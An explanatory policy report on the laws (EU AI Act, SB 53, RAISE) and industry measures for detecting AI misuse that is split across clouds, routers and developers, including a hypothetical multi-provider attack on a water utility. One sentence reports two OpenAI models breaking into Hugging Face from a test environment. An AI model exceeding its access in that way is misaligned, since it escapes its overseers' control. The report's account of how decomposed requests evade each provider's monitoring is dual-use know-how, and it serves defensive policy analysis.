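The strictest model rules in the European Union's AI Act apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties fall on the model's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. Anthropic is therefore the provider of Claude, even when AWS runs it. AWS, OpenRouter and Google don't become providers of Claude by selling access to it under Anthropic's name, though Google is the provider of its own Gemini models.

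A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original. An operator that only writes prompts and connects tools falls far below that.

Article 55 requires these providers to test their models, reduce systemic risks (including risks from how people use the models) and protect the models from theft. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that shut down a power station would probably qualify, but one at a small firm might not.

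The Article doesn't require a developer to read its customers' requests. The Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, is more specific. Its safety chapter commits them to gathering information about a model's risks after release (post-market monitoring). It suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, watching public forums for signs of misuse and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Developers choose among these methods, so a developer that never links a customer's requests to one another could still meet the commitment.

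The Code also sets deadlines for a first report. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. If an attacker uses Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic may not learn this until AWS, the victim or the police tell it. The Code calls for developers to make it easy to report incidents to them, but it doesn't require resellers to do so. Amazon and Microsoft have signed the Code, but as developers of their own models.

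The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

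The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wants to know how many safety incidents they have had, which ones affected the EU and what they changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

A duty to report works only if the company notices an incident and admits to it. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. No customer was misusing the models, but the Commission would also depend on developers to learn of misuse. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the signatories similarly complain that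 the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### The EU's rules for operators

The coding assistant's operator is a "downstream provider" because it builds a system on someone else's model. The small firm uses that system in its work, which makes it a "deployer". The rules on general-purpose models mostly give the operator rights rather than duties. The model's developer must give the operator technical information, and the AI Office has opened a channel for downstream providers to complain about developers.

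Operators and deployers do have monitoring duties if their system counts as high-risk, for example because it ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Deployers of such systems must monitor how they work, report serious incidents and keep the logs they control for at least six months, whereas clouds keep Fable requests for 30 days. But 高 reports that the EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028.

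A general coding assistant won't normally be high-risk even then. These rules are mainly meant to protect people from a system's mistakes, such as unfairly rejecting an applicant. If they helped catch a user who was attacking someone else, it would be by luck.

Since August, operators have also had to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. The employee already knows that, so the rule doesn't help with misuse.

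### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework. The law does not cover companies that only resell a model, route requests to it or build an agent on it.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Harm from misuse counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack must also have run without meaningful human oversight. The employee's break-in meets neither condition, and neither would most of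 the operations Anthropic has described.

The law could still indirectly create a duty to monitor. A large developer must explain in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical incidents, and must then comply with that framework. For instance, a company that commits to checking requests for biological weapons could face a penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to do so. A developer can avoid this by writing a vaguer framework.

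New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that bring it close to California's SB 53. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it applies to large developers and leaves out clouds, routers and operators that haven't trained a frontier model themselves, but it shortens the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours. Neither law requires a developer to report an attack on Bedrock that it never learns about.

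### Identifying cloud customers

A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would require American providers of cloud infrastructure, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, much as banks do when someone opens an account. They would also have to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

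The proposal would require cloud providers to check who their customers are and to report on what they train. It wouldn't require AWS to check what anyone asks Claude. Providers that run an approved programme against abuse could be exempted from the identity checks, so some clouds might monitor more to qualify.

The proposed rule might not apply to model access. It defines infrastructure as computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. AWS's rented servers fit that definition, but a customer who sends prompts to Claude on Bedrock isn't running software there. OpenRouter fits even less well. The rule would still help against an attacker who rents a server to run an orchestrator, because the cloud provider would have the attacker's name.

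### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Of the six companies, only Google appears in this account as a cloud reseller of other developers' models, and it also develops its own. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenRouter are not among the six. The reported commitments concern how a company controls its own work, so an auditor might ask OpenAI how it monitors its customers, but none would ask AWS how it monitors customers who use Claude on Bedrock.

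### Reporting child sexual abuse material

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. A service that knowingly fails to report can face a fine of up to $850,000 for a first violation if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it is smaller.

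The duty to report applies to each service separately, so no company can rely on another to do it. OpenRouter disclaims responsibility for what its customers send, but adds that this doesn't limit its own obligation to report. OpenAI says it is legally required to report, and gives this as its reason for keeping flagged images even when a customer has zero data retention. AWS warns Bedrock customers that the law may require them to take action as well. After reporting, a service must preserve the material for a year.

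Even this law expressly allows services not to monitor users or search for material, and the duty begins only once a service actually knows of the material. Companies scan anyway, partly because hash matching costs little and they don't want to host such images.

Extending the same rule to decomposed misuse would achieve much less. A service can get the knowledge that triggers the duty from a single image, but it may not get it from any single request when the misuse is decomposed. A duty to report would therefore have to come with a duty to keep and compare requests.

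### One attack on three routes

Suppose an attacker runs OpenClaw at home and uses a local open-weight model to plan an attack on a European water company. The agent sends the scan to Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock and requests a script from a GPT model through OpenRouter, which forwards the request to OpenAI. The attack cuts off the water supply and causes serious, irreversible disruption. Assume Anthropic and OpenAI both follow the Code of Practice.

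| Party | Duty to watch before the attack | Duty to report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | None under these laws | None under these laws |
| Anthropic | General monitoring of Claude's risks, without the Bedrock text | To the AI Office, once it learns that Claude was involved |
| OpenRouter | None under these laws | None under these laws |
| OpenAI | General monitoring of its model's risks, with the text of its part | To the AI Office, once it learns that its model was involved |
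| Attacker | Responsible for the agent under the contracts | None that an attacker would honour |

The two developers' duties overlap because both might report the same attack to the AI Office, though each would describe only the part it knew about. AWS processed the scan and OpenRouter processed the script. Each has an account for the attacker that it can close, but none of these rules requires either company to look for misuse. No rule requires anyone to connect the two requests before the water supply is cut off.

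The contracts forbid the attack on every route, but they don't fill the gap because they rely on the operator to supervise the agent, and the operator here is the attacker. If the attacker had used Foundry, Microsoft's code of conduct would have required them to detect anomalies in their own agent.

The result would be different if a company such as Perplexity ran the orchestrator for the attacker, because that company would have the trace and would have to answer to its suppliers for the whole task. It would also be different if the attacker had uploaded a known abuse image and each service had detected it. The router and the company running the model would both have had to report the image, but the law still would not have required either to report anything about the water company before the attack.

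### Who should have to look

Maria Basso, who works on AI at the World Economic Forum, told 高 that it is hard to create a single, clear line of responsibility. She thinks the companies that supply the technology and those that use it should share responsibility, under government supervision. Sharing makes sense because they know different things, but a shared duty is easy to neglect if nobody specifies who does what.

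The developer is the natural first choice because it knows its model's abilities better than anyone, can build classifiers and probes for it, and learns from attacks on all its customers. Frontier developers are also few enough that a regulator could inspect each one. The main objection is that Anthropic can't read requests on Bedrock. Lawmakers could respond by forbidding developers to sell through any cloud that doesn't monitor to an agreed standard, which is somewhat how Anthropic's rules for Fable already work. A duty on developers also wouldn't help with open-weight models that run on other people's machines.

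The law could require intermediaries to monitor, since they hold the text on those routes and may see one customer using several developers' models. US law already requires banks to watch for suspicious transactions and report them. But a monitoring duty that Amazon could easily afford might drive smaller router companies out of business. It would also give attackers, and customers who value privacy, another reason to run a router such as LiteLLM themselves.

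The operator can have the full trace of a task, and it can suspend one user without cutting off the rest. Microsoft's code shows that a supplier can ask operators to do some monitoring. But a regulator would struggle to supervise millions of operators, many of them one-person businesses. A duty on the operator also does not help when the operator is the attacker.

A basic legal duty to monitor should probably fall on the company that runs the model, whether or not that company developed it. That company is AWS for Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic for Claude on Foundry, and OpenAI for a request that OpenRouter forwards to it. The company running the model always has the text, so the duty would cover every route except a model on the attacker's own machine. Developers would have to supply the tools and knowledge needed to check their models properly, and operators that serve other people would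 have to send safety identifiers.

This would have made AWS responsible for checking the scan and OpenAI for checking the script. AWS would also have had to keep some record of ordinary Claude requests, which it currently discards, and customers would object. Both companies could have done their jobs well and still missed the attack, because each would have had only one of the two requests.

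## Ways to join the separate records

In the attack on the water company, AWS had a record of the scan, OpenAI and OpenRouter had records of the script, and only the attacker knew the plan. To connect the two requests in time, someone would have needed a clue from each and a reason to think the same person had made both.

### Sharing what one company has found

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main channel for sharing information between developers. According to its *FMF Information Sharing*, members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about threats, dangerous capabilities and flaws in models' safeguards. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the channel includes the three large clouds but no router. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 they had exchanged collections of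 jailbreaks, security flaws and safety protocols.

Recipients may use shared information only for listed safety purposes, including profiling attackers and improving misuse detection, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). But the Forum defines threats as attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to one, which may not cover someone who pays for an account and asks three harmless-looking questions.

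Developers also exchange findings about particular operations. OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan account, and Anthropic told other developers about the dating-app network. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to help one another detect distillation. Anthropic also publishes technical details that anyone can search for in their own logs, such as the dating-app studio's server address and the names of its app packages. Attackers can also read these details and learn which servers to abandon.

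This kind of sharing works well against people whom one company has already caught. de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, points out that banned users can move to another model, and argues for a central reporting system to warn other developers. The loss of privacy is fairly small because most customers never appear in a report. However, one developer's false alarm could seriously harm a customer if it led several other developers to close that person's accounts.

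The warning also has to include something the attacker will use again. After Anthropic banned the biology platform's accounts and informed other developers, the operator returned within days. Within weeks, the operator was building the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

None of this would have helped the water company. AWS had no reason to flag the scan and OpenAI had no reason to flag the script, so neither had a finding to share. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. A company that receives only a subagent's requests may not see how the attacker has organised the rest of the attack.

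Child-safety teams already share warnings on a much larger scale. In 2025, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions took part in Lantern, a programme for exchanging signals about child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* counts nearly a million signals that year, which contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. Rival companies can therefore run such an exchange for years. However, a company can often recognise an abuse image without further context, whereas one part of a decomposed attack may look like ordinary work.

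Several groups want to share information about AI threats more widely. The Forum plans to pilot this sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. The Open Secure AI Alliance has announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes an AI threat fusion centre, which would pool intelligence from different organisations. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, would rather strengthen existing channels. He told Congress that this would be faster than building new institutions, and warned that too much information could bury the important signals (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

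### Labels that follow a task

A label on every request could connect the parts of a task before anyone has found anything wrong. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session with Claude. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information about it, and an investigator could use the ID to find out whom to question after an incident. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think IDs are most justified where an AI system can have a large effect, for instance by making payments or contacting people.

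*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an ID would let a company act against the agent causing harm, as an operating system can stop one program without shutting down the computer. Most of this is still at the design stage. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found it too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale.

These proposals mainly concern the people and services that an agent deals with. To help developers detect misuse, the agent's calls to models would also have to carry the same label. Suppose an honest operator attaches one task number to all 40 calls in the security review. If the cloud platform finds something suspicious in its 18 calls, it can ask the router and developer C whether they have calls with that number. They could then compare those calls without searching everyone else's.

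As with trace IDs, an attacker who runs the orchestrator can delete the number or invent a new one for every call. A digital signature prevents some of this. An issuer signs the label with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed it. But an attacker who is also the issuer can sign 40 different labels, and all of them will pass the check.

To prevent that, the labels would have to come from someone the attacker doesn't control, and model providers would have to refuse unlabelled requests. The issuer would also have to stop people from getting new identities whenever they liked. If one router accepted unlabelled requests, the attacker could send the revealing parts there. The attacker could also run those parts on their own open-weight model, which wouldn't require a label.

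Refusing unlabelled requests would be difficult for companies that serve both agents and ordinary software. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that traditional programs don't have IDs and that giving IDs to all of them could be infeasible. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic currently requires even a safety identifier for access. Operators do use trace identifiers, but mainly to follow their own software.

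Even a compulsory task label wouldn't connect the employee's scan on Monday with the script on Friday if the employee started a new task each time. To connect them, the label would have to identify the person. Companies could then also connect a lawful user's medical questions to one model with the same user's legal questions to another. The issuer could prevent this by giving each company a different pseudonym for the person, but then only the issuer could join the records. It would also hold a list matching pseudonyms to people, which thieves and governments would both want. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

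### Comparing lists without revealing them

Companies could instead use private set intersection, a family of cryptographic methods, to find the customers they share without showing one another their customer lists. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) presents a version that reveals an item only if it appears on at least a chosen number of lists.

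Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI want to know whether the same payment card appears on both their lists of suspicious accounts:

1. They agree on a secret key, which they keep from the organisation that will do the comparison, called the aggregator.
2. Each company uses the key to turn every card number into another number. The same card always gives the same result, but the result means nothing to someone without the key.
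3. Anthropic multiplies its results by 1 and OpenAI multiplies its results by 2. They send the products to the aggregator.
4. The aggregator doubles a number from Anthropic and subtracts one from OpenAI. If the answer is zero, the card is the same.

If a card becomes 17, Anthropic sends 17 and OpenAI sends 34. The aggregator calculates 2 × 17 − 34 = 0 and tells each company which of its own entries matched. If OpenAI's card had become 40, OpenAI would have sent 80 and the result would have been −46. The real method uses much larger numbers, so a false zero is extremely unlikely.

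For a threshold of t companies, the key and the card determine the coefficients of a polynomial, c₁x + c₂x² + … + cₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹, which equals zero when x is zero. Company i sends the polynomial's value at x = i. Any t of these values are enough to calculate the value at zero, while fewer don't reveal a match. This uses Shamir's secret sharing, a standard way to divide a secret so that only a large enough group can recover it.

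Arpaci and colleagues tested the method on network logs from Canadian research and educational institutions. These institutions already look for outside IP addresses that contact several of them, because attackers often try many targets. In earlier research, this check detected 95% of attacks on multiple institutions, but it requires the institutions to send their logs to a central body in readable form. With the new method, 33 institutions could compare lists of up to 144,045 addresses each in 170 seconds. The previous best method would have taken days.

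The method doesn't transfer directly to AI misuse. An unknown address that contacts many universities is unusual, but many honest people pay several AI developers, and comparing full customer lists would mostly find them. Developers would do better to compare only customers who have already raised some suspicion.

The earlier calculation with six attack components suggests how much this could help. When three developers worked separately, they could catch an attacker who took two components from each only by flagging everyone with two, which meant flagging 11,427 of every 100,000 honest customers. Each developer could instead put customers with two components on a private list, and act only if the person also appears on another developer's list or has obtained four components from one developer.

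That rule catches the attacker however they divide the six components among the three developers. An honest customer now triggers it only if they need at least four components in total, which happens to at most 127 in 100,000 if they request each component from only one developer. The developers would therefore catch as many attackers as a single company with the whole record, and raise no more false alarms than it would. This assumes that every developer recognises the components it supplies and that the attacker keeps using the same card.

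The second assumption is the weaker one. An attacker can use a different card for each developer, and a relay mixes one customer's requests with other people's. Isak and Dressman suggest that internet addresses might be harder to spread than accounts, but they leave this to future work. The companies that receive the text of the requests would also have to take part. Anthropic doesn't receive it for requests to Claude on Bedrock, so AWS would have to make that list.

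The method also assumes that participants follow the rules. A developer could add the details of companies it was only curious about and learn whether its rivals suspected them. In the simplest version, participants have to trust the aggregator not to collude with one of them. A more complicated version protects against this by splitting the key among several parties.

The closest system built for AI misuse compares prompts rather than customers, and works within one company. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) is designed to let Microsoft's separate AI services warn one another about prompt injection and jailbreaks without sharing prompts, which privacy rules forbid. When one service flags a prompt, the software removes names and other personal details, then converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To make a fingerprint, it replaces each positive number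 with 1 and every other number with 0, then flips some of the digits at random. The other services make fingerprints of their own prompts in the same way and look for any similar to the flagged one.

The random flips make it harder to reconstruct the prompt. Each digit stays the same with probability eᵅ/(eᵅ + 1), so at α = 2 about 12% of them change. A lower α gives more privacy but makes matches less reliable. In one test, BinaryShield had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for an older fingerprinting method. In a simulation of a large company's traffic, it matched related attacks correctly 79.2% of the time, which is 93% of the rate for a version without the privacy protection.

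If developers exchanged such fingerprints, they might catch someone who takes a refused request from Claude to GPT and then to Gemini. They probably wouldn't connect the employee's scan with the script, because the two requests have different meanings. BinaryShield also can't warn other services about a prompt until one service has flagged it. There appears to be no published test of private matching of customers or prompts between AI companies.

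### Checking who the customer is

A developer that knows its customers has less need to monitor everything they do. The Frontier Model Forum describes tiered access, in which the public gets a model with its usual safeguards and verified researchers can get one with fewer restrictions. For example, a medical researcher developing a vaccine might discuss a pathogen in more detail. For classified or other sensitive work, the Forum suggests that checking who may use the model could be more appropriate than closely monitoring how it is used.

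Developers already collect information about a customer's identity and work when they offer their strongest cyber capabilities, and no rival needs to receive it. Meserole gives Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as examples of programmes that help trusted security specialists find and fix flaws.

Verification can also make monitoring more accurate. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, attacks were much easier to stop when honest users kept using the same accounts. If each account requires a separate identity, an attacker will find it harder to spread requests over many accounts at one developer. Verification doesn't reveal what the same person does at another developer unless the two companies compare identities.

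In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic found that classifiers on its stronger models had kept the researcher to its weakest ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5. It judged that these models had mainly given clerical help. The restriction limited the harm even though the work continued, and requiring customers to be verified could do the same.

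But it would have done little to protect the water company. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary model, for a scan that system administrators often need. To stop this, developers would have to verify people before selling them ordinary models too. Hundreds of millions of lawful users might then have to attach their legal names to private conversations, and people without accepted identity documents could lose access.

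Attackers can also choose a less protected model. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards made this too hard. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Verifying companies also doesn't stop a thief who uses a verified company's stolen key, or a dishonest employee of a trusted company.

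Anthropic sometimes asks for proof of identity only after it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and bans accounts that fail to provide it. This is less intrusive than checking everybody, but it works only when Anthropic has already noticed something suspicious.

### Letting an intermediary monitor the whole task

AWS, OpenRouter and companies that run orchestrators, such as Perplexity, already handle several parts of some tasks, so they could look for misuse across those parts without new data from other companies.

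A router could run Magnet and keep only its marks rather than all the text. If a customer got a scan from Claude and a script from GPT, both marks would go in that customer's row. However, Isak and Dressman didn't test attacks that combined several developers' models.

AWS and Google already monitor requests to the most capable models they host, but neither has described comparing the requests that one customer sends to different developers' models. Even a company that holds all the text may not be allowed to compare it. Gill and colleagues built BinaryShield because a large company may have to keep prompts from its different services separate.

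Lawful customers' secrets would also be at greater risk at the intermediary. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude that applications and routing services had logged and sold. Besides prompts, a full trace shows how the operator's agent divides work and which models it uses at each step. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI products of their own, so an operator may not want them to study its product this closely.

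An attacker can avoid the monitor by sending part of the task elsewhere or running the orchestrator on their own machine. The monitor would still help catch employees and thieves who misuse an honest company's agent, since they may be unable to change where it sends requests. To catch the attacker who targeted the water company, AWS and OpenRouter would have had to compare records.

### Privacy and antitrust law

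US law restricts companies' access to users' communications, but de Mello Barreto lists exceptions for consent, ordinary business, protection of the company's property and emergencies. A developer can therefore usually monitor its own service and can warn the authorities about immediate danger to life. Sending large numbers of unflagged conversations to a shared database would be harder to justify.

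Sharing internet addresses can raise privacy problems even without any conversations attached. Arpaci and colleagues note that privacy laws in the EU, Canada and California treat the addresses as personal information and allow exceptions for cybersecurity only where strictly necessary. This favours private matching, because if companies can compare their lists in minutes without revealing them, it is hard to argue that they need to hand the lists over.

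A government-run database would also raise legal questions in the United States, where the Fourth Amendment limits government searches. Courts have accepted a duty to report child sexual abuse material partly because the law doesn't require companies to search for it. De Mello Barreto thinks conversations with AI may deserve more protection than bank records because they can reveal intimate thoughts. He suggests limiting any required scanning to specific catastrophic risks, forbidding bulk transfer of unflagged conversations, and deleting records after a set period.

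The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will hold back information if joining an exchange exposes them to legal reporting requirements.

Competition law is a separate concern because the developers are rivals. Sharing a jailbreak so that everyone can block it is unlikely to affect prices or customers' choices. An agreement to refuse the same customers would be riskier, particularly if one of them was a competitor. Distillation raises this risk because the companies that American developers want to exclude also sell competing models. In June, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, especially on distillation.

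The dispute intensified in September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

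The lawsuit is about the pace of development, not sharing information about attackers, so it doesn't resolve whether the Forum's arrangements are legal. It may still make companies' lawyers more cautious about any new form of cooperation.
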